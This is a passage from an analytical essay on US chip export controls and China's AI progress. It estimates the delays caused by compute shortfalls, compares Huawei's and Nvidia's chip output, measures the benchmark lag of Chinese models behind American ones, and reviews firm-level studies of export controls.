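The formula assumes that r stays the same. If the shortfall itself grows by a factor h each year, the developer's effective compute grows by only G/h, and the delay becomes

D = ln r / ln(G/h)

where r is now the shortfall on the date when the capability would have arrived. Take a fourfold shortfall that grows by half each year, with G = 5. The delay is 14 months instead of ten. For a capability due a year later, the shortfall will have reached six and the delay 18 months. An analyst who measures r today and treats it as permanent will underestimate the delay to every later milestone.

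A chip shortage can also cause a growing delay even if the shortage never gets worse, because it also slows the improvement of algorithms, as in the equations of Whitfill and colleagues. Suppose a developer always has a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have, and its algorithms improve twofold a year instead of threefold. Its effective compute then grows tenfold a year instead of 15-fold. A capability due at the start of the shortage arrives seven months late, compared with six if algorithms had kept improving threefold, and one due two years later arrives more than eleven months late.

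A shortage of chips may also push developers to find methods that need less compute, and a follower can copy algorithms that it lacks the chips to discover. Either would make h smaller and could bring it below one, in which case the gap in effective compute would close while the gap in chips remained. Determining which of these forces is stronger requires evidence on the models themselves, which the formula does not provide.

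### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Whether China's chip shortfall widens depends largely on its own factories. McGuire compared Huawei's published plans with Nvidia's under assumptions he considered very favourable to Huawei. He assumed Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, while Nvidia's output would grow by half each year from 4.5 million chips. Huawei would still produce only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4 or 5 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. If Huawei made half as many chips, its share would fall from under 3 percent in 2025 to 1 percent in 2027.

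Huawei's share falls even though it makes more chips every year, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and McGuire expected the gap to grow to 17 times by the second half of 2027. Huawei's new chips for 2026 are weaker than its best chip of 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Huawei made the processor dies smaller because large ones are too likely to be defective when made by SMIC, which manufactures chips for Huawei.

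Epoch AI's later estimates show that McGuire's favourable assumptions were plausible. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, which matches his high case, and its 2026 output at 1.5 million, halfway between his two cases. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is still less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million, and at most 6 percent at the edges of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges. Other Chinese companies add to the total, but by Zakaria's count they supply less than a quarter of domestic computing power.

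Much of this output depends on foreign parts. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Chinese companies also stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips, only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China, and half use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

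But China's memory industry is growing, and Epoch AI expects the gap between Nvidia's production and Huawei's fully domestic production to shrink from about 200-fold in 2026 to 100-fold in 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

IFP argues that Chinese factories already produce as much as their equipment and memory allow, so imported chips would add to their output instead of replacing it. This contradicts President Trump's remark that China would make the chips itself if America did not sell them. Domestic chips can gain market share quickly simply because imports have collapsed, so forecasts of market share can make Chinese production look less constrained than it is. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expected domestic chips to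 take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end market in 2026, while the bank UBS, according to Hindustan Times, expected them to reach that share of AI processors in 2028.

### What three million H200s would add

McGuire estimated the effect of selling China three million H200s in 2026, about 9 percent of Nvidia's computing power for that year. With these chips and its own production, China would have acquired more computing power in 2026 than its factories could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. He describes this as a boost of at least two to three years.

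The H200 performs about as many calculations as an H100, so three million of them would slightly more than double Zakaria's total of 2.8 million. In the shortfall formula, doubling corresponds to about five months at G = 5 and three at G = 15. McGuire's years measure how long Chinese factories would need to reach the same annual volume. Both figures can be right, but only the one in months estimates how much earlier an AI capability would arrive.

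IFP estimated that the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China if there were no exports or smuggling. Unrestricted H200 sales would reduce that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The result depends on how many chips China would buy and on whether American companies can use the 4-bit arithmetic that Blackwell chips support and H200s do not. These ratios cover one year's production, so sales can change them far more quickly than they change the total computing power each country has accumulated.

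Actual deliveries fell far short of these scenarios. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* mentions reported orders for more than two million H200s, but in August 2026 TrendForce still considered successful shipments highly uncertain. If Beijing let in the roughly 600,000 H200s that Financial Express reported were in Hong Kong, China's computing power would rise by about a fifth on Zakaria's count, a gain of roughly a month by the formula.

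### If SMIC had bought the lithography tools

Counting imports leaves out the chips China might have made for itself. In Chris Miller's counterfactual for AI Frontiers, SMIC gets its EUV tools and becomes second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. Better tools would also have helped CXMT, China's leading memory maker, produce the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei lacks. Miller thinks that with both the tools and the memory, SMIC might have met Chinese technology companies' demand by making Huawei processors.

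He contrasts this with China's position in mid-2025. The US commerce secretary had told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, while China had legally imported around a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024. Huawei's largest supplier was a shell company that had obtained more than two million chips from TSMC. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output is four times the commerce secretary's, but many of those chips contained TSMC dies and Korean memory, so the higher estimate hardly weakens Miller's conclusion that the controls had badly held back Chinese manufacturing.

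The controls on tools also make the controls on chips more effective. If SMIC could have supplied Huawei at scale, losing access to Nvidia would have set Chinese developers back much less. The two measures together may therefore have caused a longer delay than the sum of the delays each would have caused alone.

Miller's more favourable verdict on Chinese models rests on benchmarks, where they had been fairly evenly matched with American models over the previous three years. He notes that Chinese developers had found ways around their lack of high-end chips. He also cites media reports that up to 80 percent of China's AI chips might be unused, partly because state-owned firms ran their data centres badly. He suggests that the controls may have caused some of this waste by leading state-owned firms to think they should buy AI chips, though he calls the evidence weak.

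Idle chips help to explain how the controls could have greatly reduced Chinese chip manufacturing but had so little effect on Chinese models. A laboratory needs many good chips in one place, and Chinese laboratories could still import, smuggle or rent them while Chinese factories fell behind. But Miller's benchmarks measure only how far Chinese models trailed American ones. If SMIC had been the world's second-largest maker of AI chips, China might have caught up sooner or gone ahead. His evidence is strong against the claim that controls left China far behind, but weaker against the claim that they delayed it by a few months.

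### How long a control takes to reach models

Miller also wrote before some of the effects could have appeared. After ordering chips, a company needs perhaps six to twelve months to receive and install them, and another six to eighteen to develop a model on them. A ban on chip sales should therefore begin to affect new models after one to two and a half years, and the number of users a company can serve somewhat sooner. The October 2022 rules let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 for another year, so the first models to feel the full restriction would have appeared between late 2024 and early 2026. Miller published his assessment in July 2025, about halfway through that period.

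Controls on chipmaking tools take longer to work than controls on chips because they have to affect factories before they affect the factories' customers. SMIC lost access to EUV tools in 2019, and the loss was clearly limiting its chips by about 2023. On a similar schedule, tool restrictions introduced in 2025 would reduce chip production in the late 2020s and affect models around 2030. The effect also lasts longer. Epoch AI expects SMIC to be unable to make chips denser than the 5-nanometre class until at least the end of the decade, because China's own advanced lithography machines probably won't arrive before then. Controls on memory take effect sooner than controls on tools but later than controls on chips, since the stockpile that Chinese companies built before December 2024 kept production going for more than a year.

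These intervals matter to anyone who thinks very capable AI may arrive soon. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that such policy comes too late if that AI is near, and matters less than getting more benefit from AI if it is far off. After an exchange with Erich Grunewald in the comments, the author added that chip export controls probably would matter, though production policy still might not.

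Restrictions on remote access can act faster than restrictions on sales, because a provider can end a rental but a sold chip stays with its buyer. ChinaTalk reports that the November 2026 rule gives existing providers ninety days to obtain licences, so Chinese laboratories could lose rented chips in the middle of a training run. Large companies that have stockpiled Nvidia chips can hold out longer, but if the computing power needed for a frontier model grows fivefold a year, a stockpile that doubles a company's computing power will cover only about five months of that growth.

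## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The shortfall formula converts a shortage of chips into months of lag without using data on the models themselves. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, offer a check because they show when developers in each country reached a given level of ability. By most measurements, Chinese models in 2026 trailed American ones by four to eight months. There is much less evidence on how much of that gap comes from export controls.

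### From test scores to months

Researchers measure the lag by scoring models from both countries on one scale of capability, then finding when the frontier first reached the trailing model's score. The scale has to combine many tests because the best models soon score near the maximum on any single test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), explains how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this. For each test, Epoch AI estimates how capable a model must be to score 50 percent and how steeply scores rise with capability. It then gives each model the capability score that best fits all of its results. This method accounts for differences in difficulty between tests and can score a model that hasn't taken all of them.

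Companies release models weeks or months apart, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, scored between two OpenAI models released on 5 February and 5 March, according to scaling01's provisional ECI estimate. That puts the lag between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Fitting a smooth line through each country's best models and measuring the distance between the lines gave a lag of 6.1 months. This method is less sensitive to the timing of any one release.

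All of these figures measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models are at now. The time Chinese models will need to reach today's frontier can be quite different. On scaling01's trend lines, they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its limited release in April 2026, with a range of about nine to 14 months. This is a forecast, and it relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview. But it shows how the same follower can be five months behind by the first measure and 11 months behind by the second when the leader has just made a large advance.

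### Epoch AI's series

Every model at the frontier of the ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months in that period, with a range of four to 14. For each day, it measured the time since the top American score was last no higher than the top Chinese score on that day, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. This gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model reduces it, so the average includes the wait for the next model and is longer than the lag on a typical release day.

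The longest gap was 14 months, from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model surpassed it in May 2024. At the end of the period the gap was again a little above average, as no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, then eight months old.

Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed. Analysts therefore often use the gap between open and closed models to estimate the gap between the two countries. This estimate is imperfect because some open models, such as Meta's Llama series, are American. Epoch AI put the average open-closed gap between January and May 2026 at four months, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

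Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail closed ones by four months depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. When it required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months. Epoch AI also thinks its estimates may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed laboratories don't always release their most capable models.

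### How the US government tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US Department of Commerce has its own body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) called it the most capable Chinese model it had tested and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of OpenAI's GPT-5.

CAISI's item-response model gives each AI model i a capability level θ(i) and each task j a difficulty δ(j). CAISI assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them, p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ(i) − δ(j)))). It chose the levels that best reproduced the successes and failures of 35 models on 16 benchmarks.

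On CAISI's scale, a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 12.5 times V4's, so on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

On the tests in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The two estimates differ by six months because they rely on different tests. V4 was within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. It trailed GPT-5.5 by far more on three tests that DeepSeek had not reported: 46 percent to 79 on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, 32 to 71 on a set of hacking exercises, and 44 to 78 on PortBench, which involves rewriting programs in another programming language. DeepSeek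 could not have chosen PortBench, because CAISI built it and had not published it.

Developers also train their models for public benchmarks. According to *GLM-5.3*, an Interconnects commentary on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, laboratories commonly buy training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. The commentary describes the published scores as genuine but argues that the models may be narrower than the scores suggest. If so, the two-month figure reflects DeepSeek's preparation for the tests more than its general ability.

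The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* questions CAISI's result, suggesting that a government body probably has its own political agenda. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had given some reason for that suspicion in September 2025, when he presented an earlier CAISI evaluation as showing that "American AI dominates" in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. But CAISI committed to the V4 tests before it knew the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a public science test to check that it was running the model correctly. Epoch AI, which is independent of the government, had found a similar average lag.

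The Decoder also objects that CAISI's chart shows the gap widening, while an index by the company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. Both measure the gap in points, however, and a constant lag in months becomes a growing gap in points when frontier models improve faster. CAISI says only that American models tend to lead by about eight months.

The weighting of the tests seems to me the more serious problem. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, but V4 took three mathematics tests and only one each in hacking and abstract reasoning. Those two tests produced two of its worst results and counted heavily, and CAISI had estimated the hacking score from a sample of the tasks. A different mix could easily shorten the lag by a few months. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, also from April 2026, scored between GPT-5 and a Google model from November 2025, which implies a lag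 of about five months.

### Hacking skills and the case of Kimi K3

The lag also varies by subject. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an evaluation of hacking and related skills by Britain's AI Security Institute, found that V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, that gap was six to ten months. Later in 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. For AI capabilities overall, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data showing open models four to eight months behind closed ones.

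A Chinese model's lag in hacking can be shorter or longer than its overall lag. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. It therefore trailed by about six months overall and four in hacking. For V4 Pro, by contrast, hacking was one of the weakest areas.

Estimates of the gap vary most for Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding, which covers the parts of a website that users see. In the results Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released a week earlier, on 19 of 35 benchmarks. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or multi-step tasks, and none tested hacking, biology or the handling of long texts. Kimi K3 was about a month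 and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and about five months behind on the ECI estimate. It still trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

A week after the announcement, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, the model got to step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models got to step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. These results were preliminary and came from only a few tests, and the institutes didn't use them to estimate how many months Kimi K3 trails the American models.

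Chinese models may have seemed to catch up partly because American companies held back their own. A lag calculated from public release dates shrinks when the leader withholds a model, even if the follower is no faster. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the limited release. scaling01 suspects that Kimi K3 looked so close mainly because American companies were withholding their strongest models.

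| Measurement | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese and American models | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open and closed models | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, estimated ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
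| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | 6 to 7 |

### How a gap of a few percent can be a lag of many months

Some sources measure the gap in scores instead of months, which makes it sound tiny. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage in quality. It also quoted David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that the United States was six to nine months ahead. In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 percent, down from 9 percent in May. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 83.4 for an Anthropic model.

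A small gap in scores can amount to a long lag, because the lag is roughly the gap divided by the rate at which the frontier's score rises. In early 2026, open models trailed closed ones by eight ECI points, about 5 percent of the leading model's score. scaling01 estimates that OpenAI was gaining about 14 ECI points a year and Anthropic about 18, excluding Mythos Preview. At those rates, gaining eight points takes five to seven months. The 5 percent means little by itself because the ECI has no natural zero. If Epoch AI added 100 points to every score, the percentage would shrink but the lag would stay the same.

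Tests with a maximum score can also hide a long lag. Under CAISI's statistical model, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 12.5 times V4 Pro's. On an easy test where V4 solves 96 percent of the tasks, GPT-5.5 should therefore solve 99.7 percent, a gap of less than four points. On a harder test where V4 solves 44 percent, GPT-5.5 should solve 91 percent, so the same lag produces a gap of 47 points. Actual gaps vary more than this, since models have strengths and weaknesses that a single capability number leaves out, but the narrow gaps in mathematics and the wide ones on PortBench fit the pattern.

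Score ceilings can't fully explain the LiveBench result, because both models scored well below 100. Which tests a benchmark includes matters at least as much. An updated version of V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index later in October, when the leading American model scored 58.

### Readings from October and November 2026

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced that version of the index on 27 October, rebuilding it so that 60 percent of the weight falls on tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed model and the best open one widened from three points to 12, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026) reports that the best score among models people could already download was 32.

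ITHome observes that the index had changed what it measured, and that the open models had not suddenly got worse. This supports CAISI's view that public tests overstate Chinese models' abilities, but Artificial Analysis had also added harder tasks and changed the weights, so one can't attribute all nine extra points to private questions. Kimi K3.1 Pro led every other model on one of the nine tests, which involves work at a computer's command line, but on a set of 1,000 very difficult questions it scored 37 percent, against 68 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

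A month later the gap had grown to 18 points. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports scores of 65 for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It says Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, but doesn't show how it got that figure. It also presents the six-to-seven-month gap that Barry measured in hacking as a gap in general intelligence. Almost all of the increase in the score gap since October came from a new American model. The American rule on remote access had been in force for only eight days when the article appeared, so it can hardly have affected the scores of models that companies had already trained.

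### Why a lag is not a delay

Part of the measured lag might have existed without export controls. If L is the measured lag, L₀ the lag without controls, and D(follower) and D(leader) the delays that the controls cause to each side, then

L − L₀ = D(follower) − D(leader)

Let L be the actual lag between American and Chinese models, and L₀ the lag there would have been without export controls. If the controls don't change when American companies reach a given capability, they delay Chinese companies by L − L₀. If they also free chips for American companies and bring the American date forward by a month, one month of that difference is American acceleration rather than Chinese delay. Researchers can measure L but not L₀.

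Suppose the measured lag is exactly seven months every year from 2023 to 2026. In case A, Chinese developers would have stayed seven months behind even without controls, perhaps because they always need about that long to copy an American advance. In case B, they would have narrowed the gap by two months a year without controls, and the controls have prevented this.

| Year | Measured lag | Lag without controls (A) | Delay (A) | Lag without controls (B) | Delay (B) |
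|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 2024 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 2025 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2026 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The measurements are identical in both cases, but by 2026 the controls have had no effect in case A and have delayed Chinese developers by six months in case B. If case B continued for another year, the delay would reach eight months and exceed the lag, so China would have been a month ahead without controls. The same measurements would even fit a lag of nine months without controls, if shortages had helped Chinese developers catch up by pushing them to find more efficient methods.

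If Chinese developers would not have overtaken American ones without the controls, and the controls didn't slow the American side, then the controls have delayed Chinese developers by no more than the measured lag. Most estimates put that lag at four to eight months, which on those assumptions rules out a delay of several years to the models released so far. This limit doesn't apply if China might have gone ahead without the controls, a possibility that Miller's account of the lithography tools allows.

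### The lag before October 2022

A lag measured before the chip controls would at least give L₀ a starting point, but the ECI can't provide one because its data begin in January 2023, three months after the first chip rules. For earlier years, one could compare model sizes, for example by asking when a Chinese developer first built a model as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. But size is a poor guide to capability, so a lag in size from 2021 isn't comparable with a lag in capability from 2026. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4, which had come out 40 months earlier, yet Kimi K3 was only about five months behind the frontier in capability.

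The early part of Epoch AI's series is a better substitute for a baseline from before the controls took hold. Chip controls take a year or more to affect new models, so the lags of 2023 and early 2024 mostly predate their full effect. The longest lag on record is from this period, when Chinese models took 14 months to surpass GPT-4. Most later estimates are four to eight months. Taken at face value, this comparison would mean that the controls had helped China catch up.

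Other things changed at the same time, however. GPT-4 was an unusually large advance, so a series that starts with it will tend to show a shrinking gap. Chinese developers may also have gained more from distillation in later years. scaling01 found that Chinese developers had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Its possible explanations include distillation, the fact that following is easier than leading, and developers' ability to train for visible tests. If these factors would have cut the lag to two months without controls, a six-month lag is consistent with the controls causing a four-month delay.

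The comparison is therefore evidence against the claim that chip controls left Chinese models further behind than they had been in 2023. It can't show that the delay was small, because the size of the delay depends on how quickly China would have caught up if it had had unrestricted access to chips. To estimate that, researchers need a comparison group that kept its chip suppliers over the same years.

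## Firm-level studies of export controls

Economists have found such comparison groups among Chinese manufacturers and technology companies, though not among AI laboratories. They reached conflicting results on innovation. After a 2007 American rule cut off some imports, the affected Chinese firms filed more patents, but firms that the United States put on a trade blacklist between 2013 and 2019 filed fewer. Both findings bear on the popular argument that export controls backfire because they force China to become more efficient and self-reliant.

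### A worked example of difference-in-differences

Suppose the United States stops selling a component to some Chinese firms, while similar firms that use a different component can still import theirs. The table gives invented figures for the average number of patents a firm in each group files per year.

| Group | Before the control | After the control | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected firms | 20 | 23 | +3 |
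| Unaffected firms | 10 | 15 | +5 |

The affected firms filed three more patents a year after the control, so a simple before-and-after comparison suggests that it did them no harm. But the unaffected firms gained five. If the affected firms would otherwise have gained five as well, they would have reached 25, and the control cost them two patents a year:

Effect = (23 − 20) − (15 − 10) = −2

Subtracting one group's change in patenting from the other's removes any permanent difference between the groups, such as the affected firms' larger size. It also removes anything that raised patenting equally in both, such as a national subsidy.

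The result depends on the assumption that patents in both groups would have grown in parallel without the control. If the affected firms worked in a maturing field and would have gained only three patents anyway, the control had no effect. Researchers check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, and if they did, the assumption is more believable but still unproven. Researchers also have to decide whether "parallel" means equal numbers or equal percentages. The unaffected firms' patents grew by 50 percent. At that rate, the affected firms would have reached 30 patents, which means the control reduced their total by seven instead of two.

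### The products that a 2007 rule left out

In June 2007 BIS began to require licences for certain civilian goods when the exporter knew, or should have known, that the Chinese military would use them. The draft rule had covered 77 product categories, many of them types of machinery and electrical equipment. BIS dropped 18 of these after reviewing their military value, how much America exported and whether China could buy them elsewhere. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that imported the 59 restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones, using a sample of about 10,400 firms and data from 2000 to 2013.

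The rule made affected firms 18 percentage points less likely than the other group to buy restricted products from the United States, with a standard error of 0.6 points and so a 95 percent range of about 17 to 19 points. The value of their imports of these products from all countries fell by 55 percent, so other foreign suppliers didn't make up for the lost American supply.

Affected firms also did more research. Beforehand, 32 percent reported any research spending, and that share rose by 3.6 percentage points relative to the comparison group, with a standard error of 1.1. Patent applications rose by 41 percent, with a range of roughly 23 to 60 percent based on the standard error. Liu and colleagues found that the number of applications later granted also rose. This makes simple copying an unlikely explanation, since China does not grant patents for technology that is already publicly known.

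Some of these results weakened under other methods. When the researchers paired each affected firm with a closely similar one, the increase in patents remained statistically significant, but the increase in research spending did not. When they instead weighted the comparison firms to reproduce the affected firms' past trend, the estimates stayed about the same size, but the rise in total patents was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero, probably because this method could use far fewer firms. The way BIS chose the products could also bias the results. It kept the ones with more military value, so if Beijing was increasing support for militarily useful research in the same years, the estimated effect of the American rule would include some of the effect of that support.

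The largest percentage increase was among Chinese suppliers of the restricted products, whose patents in related technologies rose by 361 percent. They started from a very low base, so the increase amounts to about seven patents a year for every hundred suppliers. Liu and colleagues also had no records of who supplied whom before 2014, so they applied the later records to the earlier years. A company that developed a successful substitute after 2007 was more likely to be selling it in 2014, so the sample may favour suppliers that innovated.

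The affected firms patented more but were not necessarily better off, since their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison group. A firm that spends a year developing a part it used to import gains a patent but, at best, ends up with the part it had before. However, patents unrelated to the restricted products rose by about the same percentage, so the firms were doing more than replacing what they had lost.

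### Patents after a blacklisting

BIS also keeps the Entity List of foreign companies and institutions that American suppliers may not sell to without a licence. Its default is to refuse licences for sales to most Chinese firms on the list. Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025), in *Technological Decoupling?*, found 182 Chinese firms on the list in a worldwide patent database and left out the few that BIS had added before 2013. They matched the rest with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patent histories. Before listing, the listed firms filed about 31 patents a year and the matched firms about 28.

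After listing, firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than expected from the comparison group, with a range of about 5 to 14 percent. When Cao and colleagues weighted patents by how often later ones cited them, the loss was 14 percent. BIS listed firms in different years, which can distort the standard calculation because it sometimes compares newly listed firms with firms already on the list. A method that avoids this gave a loss of 24 percent, with a range of about 6 to 38 percent. For high-technology patents, the category closest to AI, the standard calculation gave a loss of 4 percent, which could easily be chance, and the other method gave a loss of 21 percent.

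The loss came mainly from firms that had worked with American inventors before they were listed. These firms filed about 19 percent fewer patents afterwards, while firms without such partners filed more. Firms in the top tenth of their industry by accumulated patents had almost no loss in total patents, though they filed fewer abroad. If leading AI laboratories resemble these top firms, the average overstates the loss that a listing would cause at a laboratory such as DeepSeek.

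Listing also affected other companies. Unlisted Chinese firms in the same technical fields filed about 7 percent fewer patents, although the matched groups in this comparison differed somewhat from the start. Patenting fell in fields that draw on the listed firms' technologies and rose in fields that the listed firms draw on. American firms in the affected fields showed no overall change, but those that had worked with Chinese inventors filed fewer patents, so a control can slow research in the country that imposes it.

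### Revenue and staff after a blacklisting

Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied the same blacklist using company accounts from 2012 to 2024. All three work at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that serves the US government. Of the 1,227 listed Chinese firms, 149 had enough data. They compared these with unlisted firms in the same industries, weighting the unlisted firms to resemble the listed ones, and used the method that avoids comparisons with firms already on the list.

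Over the five years after listing, revenue was on average 58 percent lower than the comparison implied, total assets 36 percent lower and the number of employees 33 percent lower. All three declines were statistically significant. The fall in revenue grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth, but the fifth-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020. Profits and solvency (the ability to meet long-term debts) did not change significantly.

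The sample includes only firms that kept reporting for at least three years after being listed, so the solvency result leaves out any that closed quickly and may make the outcome look better than it was. The decline in revenue could overstate lost business, because Albertson and colleagues could not see whether a listed firm had moved its work, and some of its sales, to a new affiliate. They also point out that they studied a blacklist of buyers, whereas the chip rules restrict products, and that their results are not direct evidence about innovation.

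### Why the findings on innovation conflict

| Study | Control | Affected firms | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2007 product rule | Importers of 59 restricted products | Importers of 18 dropped products | Patents up 41 percent |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List | Listed firms with regular patenting | Unlisted firms with similar patent histories | Patents down 10 percent, or 24 percent by another method |
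| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List | 149 listed firms with accounts | Similar unlisted firms | Revenue down 58 percent |

Both patent studies find that companies further up the supply chain innovate more when their customers lose American technology. Their results conflict for the firms that the controls hit directly, which may be partly due to how much those firms lost. The 2007 rule denied firms particular products and reduced their sales by a few percent, whereas listing cuts a firm off from most American technology and often from American research partners. A company can assign engineers to replace a missing component, but it may have to dismiss them if it loses half its revenue.

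The firms also differed in how much they had patented before. Only 12 percent of those in the 2007 study had filed any patents in a typical earlier year, so many could begin patenting for the first time, whereas the listed firms were already active inventors. Nobody has tested either explanation on a single set of firms. Four recent papers cited by Albertson and colleagues make the conflict harder to resolve, because they found more innovation after firms were added to the Entity List, the opposite of what Cao and colleagues found for the same list.

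It isn't clear which result is the better guide for AI. The chip rules resemble the 2007 rule because they restrict products and leave most research contacts alone. But an AI laboratory depends on chips much more than a typical manufacturer depends on one imported component.

### A study of AI programmers and papers

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) applies difference-in-differences to AI itself. It compares how often programmers copied software projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, in the five weeks before and after four American policy events: the CHIPS Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For projects related to language models, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among users the researchers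 classed as Chinese and by 0.012 among those classed as American. The difference is about one extra copy of each project every seven or eight weeks.

The researchers inferred users' country from the time of day, counting activity in the first 18 hours as Chinese and in the last six as American. If the timestamps follow universal time, as GitHub's usually do, the "Chinese" group includes the whole European working day and the American morning. Chip controls also take a year or more to affect new models, so a change within five weeks can reflect expectations or publicity but is unlikely to reflect an actual shortage.

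Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers published more on making AI cheaper to run, relative to Americans, after the October 2022 rules. This is closer to the backfire argument, but the study compares numbers of contributions to papers, not shares of all AI research. The increase could therefore reflect growth in China's total AI output, which was rapid in these years, rather than a shift toward efficiency. Suppose each country publishes 1,000 AI papers a quarter, 100 of them on efficiency. If China alone doubles its output and keeps the same mix, it will publish 100 more efficiency papers than America.

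An earlier version of the study was titled *U.S. Policies Unintentionally Accelerated China's Open AI Ecosystems*. The current version reports only an association between the policies and the changes, which is all the evidence supports. Copies of code and counts of papers don't show whether Chinese models became more capable sooner.

### Did the controls backfire?

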